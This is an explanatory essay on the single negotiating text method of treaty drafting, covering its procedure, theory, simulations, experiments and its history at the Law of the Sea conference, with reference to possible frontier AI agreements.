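# Using single negotiating texts to draft international agreements on frontier AI

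## What is a single negotiating text?

A single negotiating text is one shared draft of an agreement. One person or team, the drafter, controls the wording. The parties tell the drafter what is wrong with the draft instead of tabling their own, and the drafter revises it until they accept it or give up. Negotiators mostly use the method when there are many parties, or when the parties trust each other too little to bargain well face to face. The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea began using it in 1975, and US President Jimmy Carter used it at Camp David in 1978 to mediate between Egypt and Israel.

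It is unclear whether a single negotiating text could help governments agree on rules for frontier AI. No published study appears to apply the method to frontier AI, so any conclusions have to be inferred from other negotiations.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier this year may be ordinary the next, which is awkward for a treaty that ought to last decades. Proposals for international commitments come in a few main kinds. Under testing before release, a developer or government body checks whether a model could, say, help someone build a biological weapon. Under incident warnings, a government must tell others when a model has caused or nearly caused serious harm. Limits on training restrict how large or capable a new model may be, often by capping the computing power used to train it. Inspection lets outsiders look at data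 centres, chips or company records. Its main purpose is verification, which means checking that the other parties are keeping their promises.

### One clause, drafted three ways

An invented example shows how a single text differs from the more usual ways of drafting. Two governments want a clause on warning each other about AI incidents. The first fears surprises, so it wants to hear about every incident quickly. The second fears revealing its companies' secrets, so it wants to choose what it reports.

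If they exchange rival drafts, the first government proposes this:

> Each party shall report every AI incident to the others within 24 hours.

The second replies with this:

> Each party should report serious AI incidents to the others when practicable.

Each side then defends its own sentence, and every change to it looks like a retreat.

Alternatively, a secretariat can merge the two drafts into a compilation, with square brackets around whatever the parties haven't agreed:

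> Each party [shall] [should] report [every AI incident] [serious AI incidents] to the others [within 24 hours] [when practicable].

This accurately records the disagreement, but three choices with two options each allow eight different sentences. A treaty with thirty such choices has more than a billion possible versions, and nobody is responsible for finding a good one.

With a single text, a drafter first asks both governments why they want what they want, and then writes something neither of them proposed:

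> Each party shall report to the others, within 72 hours, any AI incident that causes death or serious damage, and may leave out technical details of the model.

Under the draft, the first government still hears about the events it feared, and the second keeps its secrets. Either government may hate the draft, but their objections now concern the same sentence.

In *Negotiating by Consensus*, a study of the Law of the Sea talks, Buzan (1981) similarly defined a single negotiating text as one that offers one draft article on each issue instead of a set of alternatives. Buzan added that such a text has no status and commits nobody, but is likely to have a lot of influence on the final agreement. Delegations therefore fight over who writes the draft even though it does not bind them.

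Diplomats also speak of a rolling text, a draft updated after each round of talks. A rolling text is a single negotiating text if one drafter writes it, but not if it is a compilation that gains more brackets every week.

### The basic cycle

The consulting firm Vantage Partners described the procedure in detail in a 2002 training document, *Overview of the One-Text Procedure*. The first step is to choose a drafter, ideally a good listener who has no direct stake in the outcome and cares more about getting an agreement than about its exact terms.

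The drafter interviews each party about its interests, meaning the needs behind its stated demands. People tend to respond by arguing for their preferred solution, so the drafter keeps asking what that solution would achieve that no other would. The drafter also asks each party to describe its ideal outcome and the one it fears most, then uses the answers to write a rough first version. This can be little more than an outline, with blanks for the numbers. The drafter marks every page as being for discussion only.

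In the next step, which sets the method apart, the drafter asks each party what would be wrong with an agreement like this one and which of its interests the draft fails to meet. Nobody may accept or reject anything at this stage. The drafter doesn't defend the draft, and doesn't take edits, since edits from several parties would soon contradict each other. The thinking is that people criticise willingly, that their criticism shows what they care about, and that finding fault with a third party's draft is not a concession. For example, a negotiator who says "72 hours is too long for us" has not thereby agreed to report incidents.

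The drafter revises the text and asks again, without promising anyone a particular change. The rounds stop when the drafter can't improve the text, when further improvement isn't worth the effort, or when a deadline arrives. The drafter waits until then to ask each party to accept or reject the whole text. Each party rejects the text if it is worth less to them than their no-deal alternative, which is what they expect to get without an agreement.

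Wagner (1991), in *Processes for Impasse Resolution*, a survey of methods for breaking deadlocks, saw several weaknesses in the single negotiating text. The parties may get absorbed in the details of a final text too early, and the drafter may struggle to judge how much to include. The process will also probably need some kind of ultimatum to end it, and a yes-or-no question makes it as easy to reject the text as to accept it. Wagner thought the method worked best early on, after the parties had explained their concerns but before they had committed to their own proposals, though it could also help break a stalemate later.

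The Vantage document includes a made-up dispute over the route of a gas pipeline, which departs from the document's own advice in two ways. First, the drafter has a stake in the outcome because he works for one of the energy companies involved. Second, when he puts his text to the parties after seven more rounds, he asks whether "enough" of them will accept it, although the instructions call for everyone to accept. The cycle leaves open who should draft the text and how many parties must accept it.

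### Chairs and mediators

In a conference of many states, the drafter is usually the chair. The delegations elect the chair, who is often a diplomat from one of the participating countries, and expect neutrality in return. A single text written on that authority is a chair's text. Chairs mostly have power over procedure. Buzan noted that the president of the Law of the Sea conference ran the full sessions, led the team that revised the text, and managed the search for agreement. Chairs often have no money to offer and no way to punish anyone. They also lack full control of the wording, because delegations normally keep the right to propose amendments. A drafter following the Vantage procedure would not accept proposed amendments.

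A mediator comes from outside the dispute but may still have a stake in it. Wagner, drawing on earlier work by the political scientist Saadia Touval, described mediators of this kind. They bargain as well as mediate, and they may offer to guarantee the agreement or help carry it out. This can work well as long as they are open about their bias, because the parties then know how to weigh what the mediator tells them.

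Some mediators also make threats. Carter warned both leaders at Camp David that they could lose the benefits of their relationship with the United States. David Matz, who teaches negotiation, said in *Symposium Book Club*, a published exchange about a history of the summit, that Carter used the single text "like a hammer". It is therefore risky to treat a mediator's success as evidence of what an elected chair could do with the same technique, because the mediator may have mattered more than the draft.

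### How a group says yes

Touval's *Multilateral Negotiation* describes multilateral talks as negotiations among three or more parties over several issues at once, aimed at an agreement acceptable to all of them. In practice, the meaning of "acceptable" depends on the rule for adopting the text.

Under majority voting, a text passes if enough states vote for it, commonly two thirds at treaty conferences. States that lose the vote can't stop the text, but they can refuse to join the treaty, and an AI treaty would be worth much less without a country that has leading AI companies. Unanimity requires every party to vote in favour. Under consensus, there is no vote, and the conference adopts the text if no party formally objects. Any government can still block the text, but one that dislikes it only has to stay silent to let it pass, and may do so to avoid being blamed for wrecking the talks.

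Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor who helped to negotiate the Law of the Sea Convention, was more optimistic. *Louis B. Sohn and the Law of the Sea* (Noyes 2008) quotes his claim that in modern treaty-making a majority cannot dictate to a minority, nor can a stubborn minority hold out forever against a large majority. Only the first half of this claim follows from a consensus rule. A holdout gives way because of political pressure, a vote that the rules allow as a last resort, or a change made to win its support.

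The need for consensus can also lead drafters to be vague. Buzan pointed to a 1970 UN declaration on the seabed that used the phrase "peaceful purposes" without defining it. Every state could accept the phrase because each could interpret it differently. A clause requiring "adequate" testing of AI models would leave the same room for interpretation.

One way to win over a reluctant party is a package deal, in which nothing is agreed until everything is. A government that dislikes inspections might accept them in return for access to other countries' safety research, provided that it gets both or neither. Package deals and single texts often go together, since a drafter who controls every article can adjust one to compensate a party for another. But each can be used without the other. Parties can trade across issues while working from rival drafts, and a drafter can write a single text that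 covers only one issue.

### Where the method and its name came from

The UN was using the term by the spring of 1975. According to Lake's *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference*, the Law of the Sea conference had been stuck for six weeks when delegations asked the chairs of the three main committees to prepare what the conference called an "informal single negotiating text". Governments could use the text as a basis for study and negotiation until they next met, according to the editorial note to the United Nations' *Informal Single Negotiating Text* (1975). In July the conference president added a part on settling disputes, the United Nations' *Informal single negotiating text (part IV)* (1975). Its introduction calls the text a "procedural device" and says it was not an accepted compromise.

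Outside the UN, people mostly associate the method with Roger Fisher, another Harvard law professor, who called it the one-text procedure. Simmons, in *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text*, credits Fisher with creating it. William Ury, who worked for Fisher at the time and later wrote *Getting to Yes* with him, gave a different account in *In Memoriam* (2013), a set of tributes to Fisher by Robert Bordone and colleagues. He recalled that in early September 1978 Fisher came back from a tennis match with Cyrus Vance, the US secretary of state, who was preparing for Camp David, and asked his circle for ideas about how to run the talks. Sohn described the approach he knew from the Law of the Sea, and Fisher and Ury wrote it up for Vance.

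Ury was recalling events from 35 years earlier, and he got one detail wrong. He wrote as if the method had already produced the Law of the Sea agreement, which states concluded only in 1982. But the core of his story is well supported. Noyes confirms that Sohn was at both Harvard and the conference. Wagner's 1991 survey attributes the method to Sohn, citing the 1981 edition of *Getting to Yes*, so Fisher and Ury seem to have credited Sohn within three years of Camp David. Most likely, UN diplomats came up with the practice and the name, and Fisher and Ury turned the practice into a procedure any mediator could follow.

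Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who worked alongside Fisher at Harvard, gave a more mathematical account. *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982) treats successive drafts as steps towards a deal that nobody could improve for one party without making it worse for another. One of Raiffa's doctoral students, James Sebenius, had served on the US delegation to the conference, so the idea may have reached Harvard by more than one route, though Sebenius does not claim this in his tribute to Fisher.

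### From mandate to binding treaty

A treaty begins with a mandate, a decision by governments or by a body such as the UN General Assembly that sets out what the talks will cover. Drafting follows and can take years. At adoption, the conference fixes the final wording by vote or consensus. Governments then sign, which shows that they intend to join but usually doesn't bind them to the treaty's terms. A state binds itself by ratifying, often after its legislature has approved. The treaty usually enters into force, becoming binding on the states that have joined, only after a set number of ratifications.

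A single text helps delegations draft and adopt an agreement, but their legislatures at home may still not approve it. The Law of the Sea Convention was ready in December 1982 but came into force only in 1994. The United States helped negotiate it but, as David and Digeser note in *The United States and the Law of the Sea Treaty*, has never ratified it.

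## Why can one shared draft find a deal that rival proposals miss?

Negotiators often fail to reach a deal when one would have suited them all. At other times they accept a deal when another would have left every party better off. In *The Art and Science of Negotiation*, Raiffa attributed these failures partly to a lack of skill and thought that some disputes needed outside help. A single text is one form of such help, and its supporters offer several explanations of why it might help parties reach deals they would miss on their own.

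### Why a shared draft might help

The best-known explanation, which underlies the one-text procedure, is that people find it easier to criticise than to concede. In *Getting to Yes*, Fisher and Ury illustrate this with a husband and wife who want very different houses. The couple criticise their architect's sketches instead of defending rival plans.

Conceding is hard partly because it gives away information. If a government that demanded incident reports within 24 hours offers to accept 72, the others learn that 24 was never its limit, and they may accept the offer and then ask for 96. A government that criticizes a drafter's proposal of 72 hours reveals only which way it wants the text to move, so criticism weakens its bargaining position less than a concession would.

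People also tend to value a proposal less because an opponent made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. A text from neither side avoids this, at least if the parties believe the drafter is neutral.

A party that cares little about a clause has good reason to hide this from its opponents, since it hopes to get something in return for conceding it. If every party does this, nobody can see which trades are available. But each might tell a drafter in confidence. Raiffa's *Negotiation Analysis Supplement* includes a model letter from such a person, whom he called a neutral joint analyst. The analyst asks each side for "the truth but not necessarily the whole truth" and lets it decide what to pass on.

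A drafter can find improvements for all parties without knowing their full preferences. In *Searching for Joint Gains in Multi-Party Negotiations*, Ehtamo, Kettunen and Hämäläinen (2001) designed a method in which the parties answer fairly simple questions about their preferences, and the mediator uses the answers to find changes that help everyone. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) contrasts this kind of mediation with auctions in which the organiser collects every bidder's private values at the start and computes the best result in one step. Governments would probably find it easier to accept repeated questions than to disclose all their private values at the start.

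Finally, the parties accept or reject the whole text at the end, which keeps trades between issues open. In *Contributions of Applied Systems Analysis to International Negotiation*, Raiffa considered two countries that split 100 issues into separate talks on economics, security and so on. Each team tends to lock in a deal on its own subject, so the countries lose the chance to trade a loss on economics for a gain on security. A complete draft may also help a negotiator whose ministries disagree with each other. Raiffa thought that a specific, awkward trade-off could focus attention back home.

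Raiffa had seen negotiators use a single text to found the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a Cold War research institute with members from East and West. Several rough charters circulated, and the talks were confusing until the twelve countries asked Solly Zuckerman, a British scientist, to combine them into one text. He left many blanks, and the negotiators pushed for what they wanted in them until everyone could accept the charter, although they needed a vote to choose the location. Founding a research institute is much easier than limiting weapons, and Raiffa's recollection can't show that rival drafts would have failed.

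### A worked example

Suppose that three parties, A, B and C, each value having no deal at 42 points, where points measure how much a party likes an outcome. The first draft is worth 30 to A, 45 to B and 35 to C, so A and C would reject it. After hearing their complaints, the drafter considers three changes:

- Change X adds 20 for A, takes 5 from B and makes no difference to C.
- Change Y takes 5 from A, adds 15 for B and adds 5 for C.
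- Change Z takes 2 from A, takes 3 from B and adds 15 for C.

The changes don't affect one another, so the values simply add up. There are eight possible texts:

| Changes made | A | B | C | Who is below 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 45 | 35 | A and C |
| X | 50 | 40 | 35 | B and C |
| Y | 25 | 60 | 40 | A and C |
| Z | 28 | 42 | 50 | A |
| X and Y | 45 | 55 | 40 | C |
| X and Z | 48 | 37 | 50 | B |
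| Y and Z | 23 | 57 | 55 | A |
| X, Y and Z | 43 | 52 | 55 | Nobody |

Every single change and every pair leaves someone below 42, while all three together beat no deal for everyone.

If the parties bargained over one change at a time and each rejected any change that left it worse off, they would never change the first draft. B would veto X, A would veto Y, and both would veto Z. Rival drafts might not help either, because A's favourite text contains only X and B's contains only Y. C doesn't care about X, so it could propose all three changes without losing anything, but it would have to know how badly A wants X. A has told the drafter this and has little reason to tell C.

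The method can't produce a deal where none exists. Suppose A's prospects without a deal improve slightly, so that no deal is now worth 44 to A. The full package gives A only 43, so A rejects it. A would still accept three of the other texts, but each gives B or C less than 42. The drafter now needs a new idea, because more listening won't turn the three changes already proposed into a deal.

The example also treats each party as if all its members wanted the same thing. Raiffa described a laboratory simulation by Mayer (1988) in which a negotiator represented two colleagues, one who cared about money and one who cared about time. The negotiator had instructions to balance the two interests, which ruled out deals that would delight one colleague and mildly disappoint the other. As a result, the negotiator missed agreements that would have been better for both parties.

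### What happens with a hundred clauses?

Anyone can check eight texts by hand, but a treaty has far too many possible versions for that. Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003), in *Negotiating Complex Contracts*, used computer simulations to see how a mediated single text copes with a contract of 100 clauses, each of which is either in or out. That allows about 10^30 contracts. Each of the two simulated negotiators had a table of random values between −1 and +1, with one entry for every pair of clauses. The value of a contract to a negotiator was:

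U = Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ Sᵢ Sⱼ

Sᵢ is 1 if the contract contains clause i and 0 if it doesn't, and Hᵢⱼ is the value of having clauses i and j together. A clause's value therefore depends on what else is in the contract, as it often does in real agreements. For instance, a right to inspect a factory is worth more alongside a duty to keep records.

The simulated mediator started with a random contract and changed one clause at random. If both negotiators accepted the change, the mediator made its next change to the new version. If either rejected it, the mediator went back to the last contract both had accepted and tried another change.

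Some of the negotiators were stubborn and accepted a change only if it left them better off than the last agreed contract. Klein and colleagues called them hill-climbers. Others were flexible and sometimes accepted a loss, with a probability of e^(−loss/T). They accepted a loss equal to T about 37% of the time, but a loss ten times as large less than once in 20,000 times. T, which Klein and colleagues called the temperature, started high and gradually fell, so the flexible negotiators became stubborn too.

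In the table below, each negotiator's result is shown as a share of the best it could have got from any contract. The joint result is shown as a share of the highest possible total for the pair.

| Negotiators | First | Second | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stubborn | 73% | 74% | 86% |
| First stubborn, second flexible | 99% | 51% | 86% |
| Both flexible | 84% | 84% | 98% |

Two flexible negotiators did well because they could temporarily accept contracts that were worse for one of them on the way to contracts that were better for both. With two stubborn negotiators, the mediator typically got stuck early. In one run that Klein and colleagues presented as typical, it found only two contracts that were better for both.

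But a negotiator always does better by being stubborn. Against a flexible opponent, a stubborn negotiator gets 99% and a flexible one gets 84%. Against a stubborn opponent, the figures are about 73% and 51%. If both negotiators work this out, both are stubborn, and each gets about 73% instead of the 84% they would have had if both were flexible. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

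A flexible negotiator could protect itself by watching for stubbornness, but the signs became clear only after several hundred proposals, and 40% to 60% of the final joint value was already settled after the first 100. Klein and colleagues had more success when they made the mediator flexible instead. The new mediator sometimes kept working on a contract that one or both negotiators had rejected, though it did so less often over time. The negotiators could stay stubborn, but they now told the mediator whether they felt strongly or weakly about each proposal. The joint result rose to about 99% of the maximum.

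The simulations give some support to the one-text procedure's rule that nobody accepts or rejects anything until the end. The rule lets a drafter explore versions that a party dislikes without asking it to give anything up. The simulations also suggest that a drafter should try changes in bundles, since changes that each fail alone may work together. These are inferences, because no people took part. The simulated mediator made changes blindly, and flexible negotiators needed around 800 proposals to settle. No conference could get through that many drafts, but a human drafter who understands the parties' reasons should need far fewer.

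Later work has mostly continued to use software negotiators. *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts*, by Klein, Faratin and colleagues, refined the mediator. *Nonlinear Negotiation Approaches for Complex-Network Optimization* (2019) used a similar mediator and the same two kinds of negotiator to allocate Wi-Fi channels.

### How much power does the drafter have?

The drafter decides which text the parties vote on, which political scientists call agenda-setting power. A small change to the worked example shows how large this power can be. Suppose each party gets only 36 if there is no deal. Three texts are now better than no deal for everyone: X and Y, X and Z, and all three changes. A does best with X and Z, B with X and Y, and C with all three. None of the three is better for everyone than another, so a drafter could propose any of them and truthfully call it efficient. A drafter who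 favoured A would choose X and Z, and B would have to choose between 37 under that text and 36 with no deal.

In the original example, where having no deal was worth 42, only one text could pass, so the drafter had no such choice. The drafter's power therefore grows as the parties' alternatives to a deal get worse, which is also when they most need an agreement.

The parties choose the drafter, criticise every version and may refuse the last one, but the right to refuse doesn't help much when having no deal would be terrible. Raiffa admitted that even a neutral analyst faces a "nagging question" about which of the efficient deals is fair. Unsurprisingly, delegations in real negotiations have accused chairs of bias.

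Parties can also steer the drafter. In the version where having no deal is worth 36, suppose A tells the drafter it is worth 44. A drafter who believed this would drop the text with all three changes, which gives A 43, and write one that gives A 45 or 48, so A would gain from the lie. In the original example, the same lie would destroy the only possible deal, leaving A with 42 instead of 43. A doesn't know the others' values, so it can't be sure which situation it is in. That should discourage some bluffing, but probably not by a party that thinks the others are desperate for a deal.

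Klein and colleagues ran into this problem as soon as they let negotiators say when they felt strongly. A negotiator that claimed to feel strongly about everything got 93% of its best possible result, while its honest opponent got 66%. Rationing strong votes didn't work, because a liar could save them all for the end. The researchers solved the problem by counting how often each negotiator got its way over the other's objection and letting neither get more than three ahead. Exaggerators then wasted their wins on trivial changes and got 78%, while honest opponents got 81%, so honesty became the better strategy.

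A human drafter could keep a similar tally, and perhaps good ones already do so in their heads. It would be much harder with 150 governments, or when objections vary in importance from punctuation to a country's army.

### Does the first draft decide the last one?

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to stay close to the first figure or proposal they see. If it affects single texts, a drafter could bias the outcome before anyone has criticised the draft. *Winning a battle but losing the war* also warns that anchoring may produce worse deals overall when negotiators have several issues to trade.

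Raiffa suspected that the starting text mattered, and Korhonen, Oretskin and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of a Biased Starting Position* (1995) with business students in Helsinki and Las Cruces, New Mexico. The students bargained in pairs over pay and other terms of employment. Each pair received a series of texts, each better for both sides than the one before, and could then accept the last text or keep bargaining. Some series favoured one side throughout. The final deal then favoured the same side for seven of eight pairs in Helsinki and fourteen of fifteen in Las Cruces. Most of these pairs reduced that side's advantage, but few eliminated it.

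In Helsinki, Korhonen and colleagues also tried series of drafts that started out biased and then corrected the bias. They could find no bias in the final deals, which suggests that a drafter can repair a bad start. However, the experimenters knew exactly how many points each outcome was worth to each student, whereas a real drafter has to infer what each party values from its complaints. On the other hand, they wrote all the texts in advance, so the students' criticism couldn't improve them. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how much damage a biased first draft does when the drafter listens.

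Negotiators may not recognize that a drafter is fair. In Las Cruces, ten of the twelve students who received neutral texts thought the texts were biased. If diplomats are as suspicious as these students, each side may think a neutral text favors the other.

A first draft can also be too flawed to fix by amendment. In Raiffa's account of European Union talks on natural gas, the Dutch presidency in the first half of 1997 produced a starting text that governments could neither accept nor amend into something acceptable. Luxembourg took over the presidency that July and found a deal after the governments used a common list of issues and possible answers to share information about their interests. A drafter may need to discard the text and go back to asking questions.

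The opposite danger is that the parties stop too soon. They will accept any text that beats having no deal, even if a much better one is a few changes away. Continuing to negotiate without the drafter doesn't reliably fix this. The last text in each Helsinki series was efficient, meaning that no other deal was better for both sides. Thirteen pairs settled on a different deal, and nine of those deals could have been improved for both sides. Korhonen and colleagues treated this as statistically significant, but a fair coin would give nine or more heads in thirteen tosses about 13% of the time.

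To make the search for a better deal safer, Raiffa suggested that the parties first reach an agreement and then invite an analyst to look for a version they all prefer. They keep the original if anyone objects to the new one, so in principle nobody can lose. This would be harder with a treaty, because a government that agrees to reopen one clause may then face requests from the others to reopen the rest.

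## How did the Law of the Sea conference write its single text?

The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea met from 1973 to 1982 to write one treaty covering almost every use of the oceans, from fishing limits to mining the deep seabed. After 1975 it worked from a single text. Individual chairs wrote the early versions, but after one of them altered the mining articles in 1977, the conference made its leaders jointly responsible for revisions and required changes to have wide support.

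### Two years without a draft

In 1970 the UN General Assembly told the Seabed Committee, which was preparing for the conference, to draft articles for the treaty. The committee produced a report in several volumes but no basic draft, as the judge Tullio Treves recalled in an introduction to the *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (2008). An earlier conference, in 1958, had started with a draft that took the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, ten years to prepare.

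The first working session ran for ten weeks in Caracas in 1974. According to McWhinney's *The Codifying Conference as an Instrument of International Law*, some 5,000 delegates and observers from 148 states attended but did not reach an agreement. They did produce a paper called "Main trends", which clarified their disagreements by listing the competing solutions on the traditional law of the sea.

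In Caracas the conference had also divided its work among three committees. The First Committee dealt with mining the seabed beyond national limits. The Second had the largest share, including territorial waters, straits and fishing. The Third covered pollution and scientific research. When delegates met again in Geneva in March 1975, much of the bargaining moved into small private groups, and the Second Committee in particular had no text that all its members could use as a basis for negotiation.

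### Asking the chairs to write

On 15 April the conference president, Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, proposed that each committee's chair write a "unified text" reflecting all the current positions. United Nations' *11th Meeting of the General Committee* (1975) records several objections. Peru's delegate argued that under the conference's rules, delegations should do the drafting, not chairs. China's delegate thought it was too early, because delegations had not seriously discussed the main questions, and asked how a few people could write a text for everyone. Poland's delegate wanted the chairs to wait until the working groups had finished.

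Even the supporters wanted different kinds of text. The Soviet delegate asked for genuine compromises that would protect every group's vital interests, whereas the French delegate thought the texts should simply reflect the various trends. Tommy Koh of Singapore reassured the doubters by asking only for a text that delegations could use as a basis for negotiation and amend freely, and that would bind nobody. Amerasinghe agreed, and said he preferred Koh's phrase "single negotiating text" to his own. (Australia's delegate had used the same phrase earlier in the meeting.) Amerasinghe also admitted that no chair could write a text reflecting the views of all delegations.

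Three days later the full conference asked the chairs to go ahead. The session had opened on 17 March, so the request came in its fifth week, a little earlier than Lake's report of six weeks of deadlock suggests.

The chairs' texts had a deliberately weak status. The note that Amerasinghe attached to the part on disputes, published by the United Nations in July, preserved every proposal that delegations had already made and their right to make new ones. The 1958 draft had been a "basic proposal", which stood unless the required majority rejected it. Amerasinghe ruled out that status for the chairs' texts in the United Nations' *Memorandum by the President of the Conference* (1977).

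The texts were important despite their weak status. *The Third United Nations Law of the Sea Conference* (Krueger, Knight and colleagues, 1976), a report by private citizens advising the US government, predicted that the draft would "take on a life of its own", with delegates presuming agreement on any article that nobody strongly opposed. Governments soon relied on it outside the conference too. In *Annexes to COM(1977)139* (1977), the European Commission noted that most countries that had extended their fishing limits without waiting for a treaty cited the "law emerging" in the Second Committee.

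### Who wrote the first version?

The chairs handed out their texts on the last day of the Geneva session, so delegates could not debate them there. In *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea*, Stevenson and Oxman (1975), who had both served on the US delegation, traced where much of the texts' wording came from.

The Second Committee's chair, Galindo Pohl of El Salvador, submitted 137 articles. For the economic zone, he drew on the Evensen Group, an informal group of legal experts from about 40 countries that met daily under Jens Evensen, a Norwegian minister. For straits, he used a text from a group of moderate states led by Fiji and the United Kingdom. Smaller consultative groups supplied many details. Satya Nandan of Fiji, the committee's rapporteur, chaired some of their meetings, according to the conference's Final Act (United Nations, 1982).

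Some delegations resented the Evensen Group because it hadn't invited them. Lake called it "somewhat elitist" but representative. Treves thought delegations came to accept small groups because the results still had to go before bodies that included every delegation. This seems fair, though a state will find it hard to change an article that forty others have agreed on before it sees the text.

Alexander Yankov of Bulgaria, who chaired the Third Committee, worked with the heads of its groups on pollution and research and took several of his articles directly from their negotiations. Amerasinghe wrote the part on settling disputes, using the work of another informal group. Its members had disagreed about which court should hear cases, so they proposed that each state choose among arbitration, a new tribunal and the International Court of Justice.

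The First Committee had more trouble producing its text. Christopher Pinto of Sri Lanka, who led its working group, wrote a first draft that mostly reflected the views of developing countries. He then consulted both sides privately and revised the draft, but missed the deadline. The committee's chair, Paul Engo of Cameroon, submitted a text that Krueger and colleagues described as an extensive rewriting of Pinto's work. In their view, it leaned much further towards the Group of 77, which by then had more than 100 developing countries.

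The two versions differed on who would control seabed mining. Both had a council to supervise it. Engo's text gave six of the council's 36 seats to countries with large investments, advanced technology or heavy mineral imports, and required two thirds of the votes plus one for important decisions. Pinto's revised text reserved nine seats for the most industrialised countries with a large stake in mining, and required three quarters of the votes. Industrialised countries could therefore have blocked decisions more easily under Pinto's version.

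The chair's text left out the compromise that Pinto's consultations had produced. To explain this, Stevenson and Oxman emphasised the missed deadline, while Krueger and colleagues emphasised Engo's rewriting. The explanations are compatible, and both come from Americans, who disliked the result.

### How the economic zone changed

The articles on the exclusive economic zone show how the drafting worked when it went well. The zone is a belt of sea up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, in which the coastal state controls fishing, drilling and other uses of resources.

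In Caracas there had been alternative versions of the rules for the exclusive economic zone, but the 1975 text contained only one. The coastal state would have sovereign rights over the zone's resources, while all states would keep their freedom to sail and fly through it and to use it in other ways related to "navigation and communication".

This left the zone's legal status open. If the zone was part of the high seas, foreign states could claim any right the treaty didn't mention. If it resembled territorial waters, the coastal state could claim those rights instead. The right to hold naval exercises is an example, since they are not obviously a form of navigation or communication.

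Andrés Aguilar of Venezuela, who chaired the Second Committee at most other sessions, returned as chair in 1976. He revised the text that spring after the committee had gone through it article by article. That summer, a small group met seven times to discuss the zone's legal status. According to *Report by Mr. Andres Aguilar M.* (Aguilar, 1976), the group tried to reword two articles so that the zone would resemble neither the high seas nor territorial waters. He thought the group came very close to a solution.

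Aguilar chose not to write the compromise himself. He had already hinted at possible solutions in a note to the revised text, and he worried that a new draft under a chair's name would confuse delegations about the revised text's status. He thought delegations should propose their own compromises at this stage.

The solution went into the 1977 text and stayed in the final convention. In the zone, foreign states have the high-seas freedoms of navigation, overflight and laying cables, plus other lawful uses related to "these freedoms" rather than to navigation and communication. Article 58 grants these rights by referring to the list of high-seas freedoms in Article 87, but the convention never says that the zone is part of the high seas. This gave naval powers the freedoms they wanted without the label that coastal states feared. Each side must also have what Treves calls "due regard" for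 the other's rights. Governments agreed on this text but still argue about whether it permits military exercises.

### The dispute over Engo's mining articles

In June 1977 the conference decided to combine the four parts of the text into one. It asked its president, Amerasinghe, and the three committee chairs to do this as a team, but gave each chair the final say over his own committee's subjects. Amerasinghe could only make suggestions on those subjects. In his memorandum he stressed that each chair was fully responsible for his own articles, even though they worked as a team.

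The hardest of those subjects was who would mine nodules, the metal-rich lumps on the deep ocean floor. Developing countries wanted a new international body, the Authority, to control mining and do much of it through its own company, the Enterprise. Industrialised countries wanted guaranteed access for their own firms. Evensen had held talks on the problem in Geneva early that year and circulated some ideas. Engo welcomed them in a statement recorded by the United Nations. During the summer session Evensen coordinated the committee's talks on a mining system and produced a compromise draft.

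Engo changed it before it went into the composite text. Amerasinghe's memorandum passes on his reasons for several of the mining provisions:

- Contracts with companies had to help the Authority carry out its main functions. Engo wanted to make sure that the Enterprise and developing countries would not fall behind.
- Several articles called for the transfer of mining technology to the Enterprise. Engo considered this essential, though he conceded that some of the references might be unnecessary or in the wrong place.
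- A new clause covered what would happen if a later conference failed to agree on how to revise the mining system. Engo offered it as a possible compromise because many delegates doubted that a review would change anything.

Elliot Richardson, who led the US delegation, rejected the mining articles and protested the way Engo had produced them. The United States said it would reconsider whether to stay in the talks. It could also license its own companies instead of joining a treaty. In July 1978 the House of Representatives passed a seabed mining bill by 312 votes to 80 (Oxman, 1979, *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of The Sea*).

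Engo had a reasonable defence. His mandate let him make changes he thought would help bring about agreement, even on points the negotiations had not settled. Evensen's draft was only a proposal, and many developing countries preferred a stronger Authority. But a chair's text is useful only if the main parties will negotiate from it, and the country with the most advanced mining companies no longer trusted how this one had been written. The mandate was at least as much to blame as Engo, because it let one person overrule months of talks without first consulting the conference.

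### Taking control away from individual chairs

The next session, in spring 1978, began with an argument over whether Amerasinghe could remain president now that he no longer belonged to Sri Lanka's delegation. The president had no formal power over the outcome of the negotiations, but states evidently considered the post important. The conference voted to keep him, with support mainly from Africa and Asia and opposition from Latin America.

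The conference then changed how its leaders could revise the text. Under the new rule, changes should come from the negotiations. The president or a chair could introduce one on his own initiative only if he first presented it to the full conference, where it had to have "widespread and substantial support" and make consensus substantially more likely. Under the draft of the rule, a change had to be acceptable to an "overwhelming majority" instead, with the same requirement about consensus. The United Nations' *Reports of the Committees and Negotiating Groups* (1978) contains both versions.

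The adopted phrase is vaguer, but it probably protected minorities better. The Group of 77 had about two thirds of the states at the conference, so it could come close to an overwhelming majority by itself. But support would be much harder to call "widespread" if every industrialised country objected.

The conference also made revision the "collective responsibility" of the president and the committee chairs, whom delegates called the Collegium, reversing the previous year's arrangement. Engo remained chair of the First Committee, but the conference divided that committee's hardest questions among three negotiating groups. Francis Njenga of Kenya led the group on the mining system, Koh led the one on finances, and Engo led the one on the Authority's internal organs. Four other groups dealt with disputes elsewhere in the treaty, including one under Nandan on fishing rights for landlocked and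 other disadvantaged states. Each group had a core of the countries most concerned, but any delegation could join.

A group's chair could still write compromise proposals, but they entered the single text only after he reported them, the full conference discussed them and the Collegium judged that they had enough support. The table shows how control of the text changed over the years.

| Date | Version | Who controlled the wording |
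|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Informal single negotiating text | Each committee chair for his own part; the president for disputes |
| 1976 | Revised single negotiating text | The same |
| 1977 | Informal composite negotiating text | The president and chairs as a team, but each chair had the final say on his own subjects |
| 1979 | First revision of the composite text | The leadership jointly, under the 1978 rule |
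| Spring 1980 | Second revision | The same |
| Summer 1980 | Third revision, called a draft convention but still informal | The same |
| 1981 | Official draft convention | The same |

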